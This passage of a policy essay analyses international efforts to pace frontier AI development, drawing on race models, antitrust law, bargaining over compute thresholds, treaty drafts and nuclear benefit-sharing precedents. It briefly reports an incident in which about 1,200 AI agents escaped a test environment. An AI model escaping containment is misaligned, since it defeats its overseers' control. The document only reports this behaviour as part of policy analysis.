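Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical cases fit their theory, but they chose the cases to illustrate it, not to test it. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, when the two sides were close in capability, and the United States hurried one into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. In the missile race of the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Americans believed they were far behind and built as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of private information, but it is equally a case of false information, and it suggests that a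 body that passes on unchecked claims about capability could do more harm than one that passes on nothing.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models, the teams choose their level of safety once and can't make a deal. They can learn about each other's strength, but not about the danger itself or whether a rival is keeping a promise. The result depends on these assumptions, and two models from 2026 drop some of them.

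*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of safety research. Each company can promise to keep pace with safety research and threaten to race if the other breaks away. But if a company sees its rival's progress only after a lag L, when the rival releases a model, the rival can cheat and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the company responds. If g is one half, six months of secret racing yields a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

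Fudenberg and Koh found that at low levels of danger no deal holds, however short the lag. If the danger is high enough, restraint can last however long the lag. In between, it lasts only if the lag is below a certain limit, as in the simple repeated game. Here the parties need to see each other's internal capability, which is hazardous to reveal in a one-off race.

Faster news can still hurt. In an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had each company decide when to stop for good, while news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. Take their numerical example and read its unit of time as a year, so that racing brings disaster after one year on average. Two companies that know each other to be rational can get stuck in an endless race only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. The trouble starts when each suspects that the other will never stop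 whatever happens. Suppose each gives the other only an 8 percent chance of being rational. The effect of the average delay is then

- above about 2.3 years: both may stop together at an agreed date, although an endless race is also possible;
- between about seven months and 2.3 years: rational companies race until disaster, because each would sooner wait for proof that the other has stopped;
- below about seven months: stopping first pays, because a rational rival will soon follow.

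The exact figures mean little outside the example, but a modest improvement in monitoring can break an agreement that depended on a shared date. A body that wants rivals to rely on its reports would do better to deliver them quickly from the start.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum that differed between groups. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. Players chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it, which suggests that learning of a rival's unsafe choices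 makes people more likely to take risks themselves. Both findings are exploratory, and because every group could see its rival, we can't tell from the experiment whether hiding the score would have helped.

### What a company gives away

Companies have a simpler reason to keep quiet. Their training methods, choice of data, techniques for saving compute and release schedules would all help a competitor catch up. Most countries protect such information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can keep that protection when it shares the information with an international body under a duty of confidentiality. If the information leaks, a court can award damages but can't undo what competitors have learned.

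Information about incidents, failed safeguards and dangerous capabilities is mostly useful for safety. A competitor would learn little about training a better model from an account of how agents got out of a test environment. The details of a failed safeguard are more sensitive, but only until the developer fixes it.

Sharing some facts can make a race both safer and more dangerous. Governments can use a high score on a hacking test to identify a dangerous model, but the developer can also use it to attract customers, and rivals can use it to judge how close the race is. If a developer learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, that may be its most valuable secret. It is also what regulators most need to know, because a compute threshold would then miss models it was meant to cover.

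Even a plain incident report reveals information to competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's account of the Hugging Face attack, reports that about 95 percent of some 1,200 escaped agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and that OpenAI afterwards paused work on its next-generation model, Astra. Competitors learned that a stronger model existed and that its successor would be late. OpenAI could hardly have explained the accident without mentioning the stronger model, but it could have kept the delay private.

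### What competition law allows

Developers already share some safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a legal waiver to talk to them, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

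Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go further, and in the September essay that called for slower development he asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

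Good intentions may not be enough of a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. European law also restricts agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

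American officials mostly think that honest safety work needs no exemption from antitrust law. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Its current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, and pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies may exchange technical data on cyber threats. But a pacing deal would need information about the pace of development, capabilities and release dates, and according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on those.

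Others suspect a trick. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected to companies asking for regulation and an exemption at once, because the combination could shield them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver.

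Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and the reply by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement, since rivals may say similar things independently. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep engineers from discussing schedules with competitors.

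An international body could avoid much of this difficulty if governments set the pace by law, because each company would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its rivals. The body would still have to prevent companies from using its meetings to fix prices or divide up customers.

### Releasing less than everything

Designers of such a body have several ways to pass on what is useful for safety and hold back the rest.

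| Remedy | What it protects | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted intermediary | Methods, schedules and the exact gap between rivals | Others must take the intermediary's word, and one leak can expose every developer |
| Aggregated release | Each developer's own figures, if many contribute | The identity of whoever is causing the problem |
| Delayed release | Current plans and flaws that are still open | The chance to respond in time |
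| Disclosure at a threshold | Everything below the threshold | Early warning of what is approaching it |

Under Amodei's proposal, independent evaluators from an organisation such as METR would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Fudenberg and Koh mention the same arrangement as a way to shorten the lag. In their model, a company that is keeping pace needs to know only whether its rival has kept pace too. An evaluator could answer yes or no without revealing test scores or methods. The parties could then police a deal while learning less about how close the race is, although a "no" would probably start a race whatever else the evaluator left out. Technical checks that confirm facts about a training run without exposing its contents could make the evaluator's report easier to believe.

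Aggregation suits industries with many firms. From 1996 to 2023, American guidance on health care surveys generally treated them as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. Frontier AI has so few developers that it would struggle to meet these conditions. If three developers report their training compute and the body publishes the average, each can use its own figure to work out the other two's combined total. With two developers, each can work out the other's figure. Averages work better for counts of minor incidents across dozens of companies.

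It makes sense to delay sharing the details of an unfixed flaw, but delaying evidence that somebody is breaking a pacing deal adds to the cheat's lead every month. The case for delaying a model's release is different again. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares immediate public release with a temporary gap in capability and finds that the gap leaves people better off. The result is suggestive at best, because a panel of language models estimated what each model can do.

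Disclosure at a threshold keeps routine work private, but a public notice that one developer has crossed it can push a close rival to hurry, as Sputnik pushed the United States. Sending the notice only to the body and the governments concerned would reduce that risk, as long as the governments don't pass it on to their own companies.

Staying silent can also reveal information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes an example in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak. The system gains by announcing that the defender is strong, because this deters an attacker, but an attacker who hears nothing can then infer that the defender is weak. Committing beforehand to a rule about what to reveal avoids this problem. Developers face a similar temptation to announce good results to investors and stay quiet about the rest. A body could therefore fix the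 reporting rule before anyone knows who will cross the threshold first, and require every developer to submit the same form on the same dates, even if it has nothing to report.

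## Agreeing who must hold back, and by how much

A common reporting rule doesn't settle where the thresholds lie or what a developer must do when it reaches one. Rivals have good reason to disagree about both, because the developer closest to a limit has to stop first, which gives everyone behind it time to catch up. An agreement therefore has to specify how developers will share the burden of restraint.

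### The terms in dispute

Most proposals limit training compute. A limit on chips would also affect a country that uses its data centres only to serve customers. A limit on capability targets the danger most directly, but governments could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Luca Righetti's point that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that answers questions about biology may still be no help to a novice trying to build a weapon.

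*AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own capability thresholds but share no benchmark. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve.

After choosing a measure, states must also agree on a threshold. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Rules adopted so far mostly start higher. The EU's AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in its highest risk class, and a now-revoked order by President Biden required reports above 10²⁶. Researchers also disagree about whether to count compute used to improve a model after its main training run.

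The limit's starting date also affects how much each company loses. A company that has just finished a large training run would lose little from a limit that began tomorrow, while a rival about to start one could lose a whole generation of models. Exemptions shift the burden too, because developers would ask to continue safety research, some of which also makes models more useful.

Some proposals would let only a joint international laboratory train larger models. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft by Tolga Bilge in which only the laboratory may train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rivals would then have to agree on who hosts the laboratory and who may use its models.

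The principle of equal treatment does little to settle who must hold back, or by how much. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. A deal could limit how much of this capacity each country uses, measured in percentage points of today's world total.

| Rule | United States | China | American advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
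| No limit | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| Each gives up a third | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Each gives up 10 points | 65 | 5 | 13 to 1 |
| Each may use at most 15 points | 15 | 15 | 1 to 1 |

Each of the three limits treats both countries equally in some sense. The first keeps the American advantage, the second more than doubles it and the third removes it.

### The range of possible deals

Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 in total to a leader and a follower. Without one, the leader expects 55 and the follower 25, and the other 20 is lost to the race between them. Neither will accept less than it expects without an agreement, so the leader must get at least 55 and can't get more than 75. An equal split falls outside this bargaining range.

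A natural compromise is to give each side what it would have had without a deal and divide the surplus of 20 equally. The leader then gets 65 and the follower 35. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that a few plausible conditions on a bargain lead to this division.

This gives governments that expect to negotiate a slowdown a reason to race first. If the follower speeds up before the talks and raises its prospects without a deal from 25 to 35, the surplus shrinks to 10, but the follower's share rises to 40. A side gains half a point in the settlement for every point it adds to its prospects without a deal.

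Both sides also need to know roughly what the other would accept. Suppose the follower may have found a better training method in secret, which would raise its fallback to 40. The leader can't tell, still expects 55 without a deal, and has to make one final offer. If it offers 40, the follower accepts in either case and the leader keeps 60. If it offers 25, it keeps 75 when the follower is weak, but a strong follower refuses and the leader is left with 55. Let q be the chance that the follower is strong. The low offer is better for the leader when

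75(1 − q) + 55q > 60,

which holds whenever q is below 0.75. At q = 0.5, the leader makes the low offer, and half the time it loses a deal that would have left both sides better off. The follower could announce that it is strong, but a weak one would say the same to gain another 15. It could prove its strength by showing the leader its method, and would then have given the method away.

Two sides can also be sincere but mistaken about how they would fare without a deal. Suppose they are dividing 100. If the leader expects 70 without a deal and the follower expects 35, their demands add up to 105 and no division will satisfy both. Even Americans who follow AI closely disagree about the size of their country's lead. Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model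 over safety concerns*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes the view that the lead is larger than Amodei thinks.

### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

Patience helps states sustain restraint in the repeated race, but it can also delay the agreement itself, as the political scientist James Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States must first agree on the terms of a deal, and the longer the deal will last, the more they can gain by holding out for better ones.

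Fearon's model has two possible deals. One gives A a share x of the benefits, the other gives A a smaller share y, and B gets the rest. Each side holds out for the version it prefers. Until one gives in, both pay a yearly cost, c₁ for A and c₂ for B, for having no agreement. The discount rate r measures impatience, so a patient player has a low r. If neither side gives in at once, the average wait is

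(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If x is 0.6, y is 0.4 and each cost is 0.1, the formula reduces to 0.2/r. The average wait is then two years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, four at 5 percent and ten at 2 percent. A patient player gains more from better terms because it values all the years in which it will enjoy them, and it loses less by waiting.

Better checking has a similar double effect. It makes cheating easier to catch, but it also gives each side more reason to fight over the terms, which would be worth nothing if nobody could enforce either deal. Fearon finds this pattern in the Cold War. In the 1950s, when the American government saw no reliable way to check Soviet disarmament, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used arms talks mainly to win over public opinion. In the 1960s, reconnaissance satellites made it possible to count missiles. The two governments then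 bargained seriously over the SALT I agreement of 1972, and the main obstacle became agreeing which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

As Fearon concedes, the Cold War evidence is weaker than it looks, because talks about an unenforceable deal rarely get far enough for historians to study. A government's patience is also hard to measure. Real negotiators can choose among many more than two deals, which gives them more room for compromise than they have in the model.

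Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce. Suppose, in the same model, that a cheater earns 2 a year until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends for good. With a discount rate of 10 percent and the same costs as before, an even division holds if cheating is detected within 3.4 years. A side that receives only 0.3 will cheat if detection takes longer than 2.1 years. A deal that favours the leader may therefore need better inspectors than an equal one.

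### Promises that a shift in power undoes

A deal that starts inside the bargaining range can later fall outside it. Suppose the leader accepts 65 and the follower 35, and the slowdown lets the follower catch up within two years. Each would then expect 40 without a deal. The follower gets only 35 under the deal, so it threatens to leave, and they renegotiate, splitting the surplus equally so that each gets 50.

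The leader can foresee this. If it refuses the deal today, it expects 55 throughout. If it accepts, it gets 65 for two years and 50 afterwards. It does better to refuse when more than two thirds of the total value lies in the later period. The follower may sincerely promise never to reopen the terms, but in two years it will have no reason to keep its word. Better early terms would make the leader more willing to accept. If it received 75 for the first two years, it would accept as long as the later period held no more than 80 percent of the value.

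China has the opposite worry. If both countries stopped large training runs but kept building data centres and improving their methods, the United States could end the pause with a greater advantage in chips. It would then no longer need the deal, so its promise to share the gains would depend on its goodwill. Limits on chip production could reduce this danger, but the two countries would have to negotiate those too.

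### What a body adds to the bargaining

An international body can reduce some of the causes of failure, though it can't make rivals want the same terms. Shared estimates of computing capacity, training efficiency and the gap between countries would help correct sincere mistakes. In the case where the leader expects 70 and the follower 35, estimates that brought these figures down to 60 and 30 would reopen a bargaining range of 10. Secrets are harder to deal with. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's fallback is private and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without outside money can secure every worthwhile deal.

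With a formula, governments don't have to negotiate each country's burden separately. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer required the same percentage cuts from all industrialised countries, measured against what each had used in 1986. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. A formula for AI would also need a baseline, and setting it in the past would prevent countries from inflating it by building more data centres.

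Trading concessions across issues, which is easier in a standing forum, can also make a deal possible. Suppose the leader would lose 5 from a training limit and the follower would gain 15, while the leader would gain 10 from stronger protection against model theft and the follower would lose 3. Each proposal would fail alone because one side would lose, but together they leave the leader 5 better off and the follower 12. In other deals, payments or access to AI could compensate the side that would otherwise lose.

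Scheduled revision gives each side less reason to fight over the first deal. In Fearon's example with a discount rate of 5 percent, the better terms are worth 4 if the deal lasts forever and about 0.4 if it lasts two years. The effect is weaker if both sides expect the first deal to serve as the model for later ones. Much also depends on what happens if they can't agree at the revision date, because if the old limit lapses, a side that wants to race can simply wait.

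A body can set deadlines for the talks, but Fearon finds that trade negotiators mostly ignored the ones they set themselves. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came only when the American delegation's authority from Congress to negotiate was about to expire.

### Two drafts from 2025

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, set out one of the strictest proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. An executive council led by the United States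 and China would govern the agreement, which might last for decades.

The upper limit is low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and a plausible frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 120 times the limit. The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper limit.

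One limit for everyone resembles the equal split that the leader refused above, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead. They expect leaders to accept this once they understand the danger. The example partly supports them. If the leader comes to believe that racing carries a 10 percent chance of losing everything, a risk that a deal would remove, its fallback drops from 55 to 49.5 and it will accept 50. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, but that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

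They therefore propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and tighten the rules in stages. Early stages are easier to accept because less depends on them. But the balance of power may shift between stages, and one side may then refuse the next one.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025 would require developers above a compute threshold to pass audits of their models, information security and management, but it has no outright ban. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

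A conditional rule may be easier to sign because nobody knows in advance who will fail an audit. Part of the bargaining then moves to the auditors. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so many results will be inconclusive, and whether work continues will often depend on who has the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue in another proposal that developers should have to prove a model is safe, which means an unclear result would stop the work. It would not stop if auditors had to prove the model dangerous.

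### How a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms and data let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow more capable models each year, as follows.

| Years after the start | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches an earlier run of | Limit that would hold capability steady |
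| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After about four years and four months, a permitted run would match the frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By then, the limit needed to hold capability steady would have dropped below 10²² FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips can reach in less than three weeks.

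The estimate may be out of date. WPXI reports that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI now helps with the research. That figure covers one company and includes the effect of more chips, so it doesn't translate directly into training efficiency. If efficiency gains have also doubled in speed, to ninefold a year, a permitted run would match the frontier run in a little over two years. A strict agreement would probably slow these gains by making large experiments illegal, but nobody knows by how much.

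Frequent revision helps. Miotti and Wasil would review their limit at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest a review every couple of months. At a factor of three a year, a limit loosens threefold between annual reviews, but only by about 20 percent in two months. The parties could also agree on a limit that shrinks automatically unless they vote to stop it, so delay would no longer favour those who want to race. But a shrinking limit gradually covers smaller companies and universities, and eventually consumer computers.

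For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training. A single discovery can undo years of adjustment. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have to track the work of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, which is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions would normally be a bad idea.

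### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that no company or country wants to slow down alone because of competitive pressure. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask for the option of a slowdown but do not set its terms.

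Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support preparing for pacing but aren't sure its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. They also want rules that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. That is difficult if a cautious country is behind and the limit preserves the leader's advantage.

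In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. But he would not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would therefore offer China a deal while worsening its prospects without one. This strengthens the American bargaining position, but it also makes the offer look like a way to keep China behind.

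The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing was hostile to the plan and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The state-run newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global governance. These complaints are about the terms and who sets them, which fits China's preference for the UN as the main forum, and they don't rule out all restraint.

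Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. Dulles reasoned similarly in 1955, when he wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Holding out makes sense for a leader who expects the other side to tire of competing first, but American voters may tire of it too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In Fearon's model, the side that suffers less without a deal has more bargaining power, so this pressure could lead an American president to negotiate but weaken the American position in the negotiations.

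On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for laws on risk assessments, outside testing and a slower pace, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier company.

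The six-week delay looks like a much smaller concession when measured by its effect on capability than when measured as a share of the lead. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of six to twelve months. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that modelled the three measures.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
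| --- | --- |
| Start one model's main training six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| Wait 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The first effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates that effect, and all the figures are very uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods also assume that companies apply a waiting period to every new model until AI research is fully automated. Still, negotiators who considered only when training runs start could make large concessions and gain very little time.

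Other critics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check either the original date or the new one. The company had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after the first essay, objects that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to help set. This gives rivals a reason to want someone else to choose the terms, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

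The United States can slow down alone only as long as its lead lasts. Amodei estimates that lead at about a year at most, and in September he hoped to gain an extra year or two, so even his plan may need China's cooperation. Lifland thinks the world needs many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

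Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused too. thezvi has asked him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined.

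## Sharing access, computing power and revenue

Any lasting limit on training would also need the consent of countries that will never build a frontier model. They can host data centres, resell chips and refuse to admit inspectors, so a developer that had to stop training at home could move its next run to a country that hadn't signed. But these countries have little reason to sign. If others limit training, they are safer whether or not they sign, and signing subjects them to inspections and may lose them investment in data centres.

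Benefit sharing means giving others access to AI models, compute, know-how or revenue, often in return for accepting rules. An international body can reserve these benefits for its members, which it can't do with safety, so they can give countries a reason to join. They can also make a deal acceptable to a country that would otherwise refuse it.

### The nuclear bargain

The usual precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts how the deal came about. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that the draft gave the nuclear powers a permanent privilege and gave other countries nothing. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within ten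 years, so the superpowers had to take the objection seriously, and they revised the text.

Under Article III of the final Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of their civilian nuclear work. Under Article IV, all parties promise to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first inspection rules, from around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

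The IAEA delivers much of the promised help itself, as training, equipment and advice. DevelopmentAid reports that in 2024 the agency supplied countries with cancer-treatment equipment and expanded its network of regional cancer-care centres to 11. The agency also advises governments on preventing reactor accidents and guarding nuclear fuel against theft, which protects their neighbours too.

Recipients complain about funding and export restrictions. The main fund for this work depends on voluntary contributions, and the IAEA tracks how far members' payments fall short of the target each year. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026), to which most developing countries belong, called peaceful cooperation an integral part of the treaty's "grand bargain". In a working paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties asked suppliers to stop restricting nuclear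 exports to states that already accept full inspections. Suppliers are most reluctant to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, because these can also produce material for bombs. In 2008 suppliers made treaty membership look less valuable by relaxing their rules for India, which has tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, but nobody knows how much of this is due to the bargain. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme, although countries that don't want the bomb are also the most likely to join. Another scholar found that the prospect of getting civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to sign, especially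 after India's first test in 1974, when most suppliers began to require buyers to sign.

The nuclear bargain also relies on a physical distinction that AI lacks. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent, so inspectors can measure the difference. A general-purpose model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in a hospital's software can also help an attacker find them.

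### Sharing knowledge to stop a race

Stafford and Trager built a model to find out when a similar trade would work between two rivals in AI. In the model, two states do research, and each discovery builds on the last. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI", an advance so large that it ends the race. The research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

The leader offers to give the follower one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. In return, the follower does no research. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

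In one of their numerical examples, research costs a state 1 per period and produces a discovery 40 percent of the time. One discovery in ten is the transformative one, so a leader working alone needs 25 periods on average. From then on the winner gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4. The result depends on the size of the lead:

| Leader's head start | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 discovery | The follower prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking |
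| 2 discoveries | Both keep the deal |
| 3 or more | The leader prefers to race, because it will probably win anyway |

If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails whatever the gap between leader and follower, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. It also fails at every gap if ordinary AI research is so rewarding that both states prefer to do their own and keep the results. If ordinary research yields little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

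Paying the follower in cash can fail where sharing knowledge works. Cash adds nothing to the follower's knowledge while the leader moves ahead. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before that point, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Stafford and Trager find this problem when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Under other conditions, only cash works. They mention access to a model through an online service as another way to compensate a follower without sharing knowledge. It probably has the same weakness as cash, since using a model doesn't teach the follower how to build one.

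The deal can hold despite some cheating. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret but still prefers to keep the deal if transformative AI is a long way off or if accidents are likely and damaging. In another, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, and the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule instead.

This bargain affects who races but does nothing to slow the leader. It also requires the follower to accept that it will lose, which China is unlikely to do. Middle powers might accept losing, but most are too far behind to pose much threat to the leader. In the model, a leader shares with a distant follower only if the follower's accidents would hurt the leader enough. Smaller countries therefore have to bargain mostly with other assets, such as data centre sites, a place in the chip supply chain or a large market.

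Helping a follower catch up can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile follower pursues a risky technology only once it has caught up with the leader. The deal above avoids this by keeping the gap constant, but in practice knowledge is hard to share in equal units.

### What a body could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from researchers mostly at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to make their own choices about technology, and the geopolitical interest of the states that lead in AI. These motives call for different kinds of sharing. A government that wants independence will ask for chips and experts it can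 keep, while a leading state that shares in exchange for compliance will prefer to offer something it can take back.

| Offer | Who pays | How to measure it | Can the provider withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
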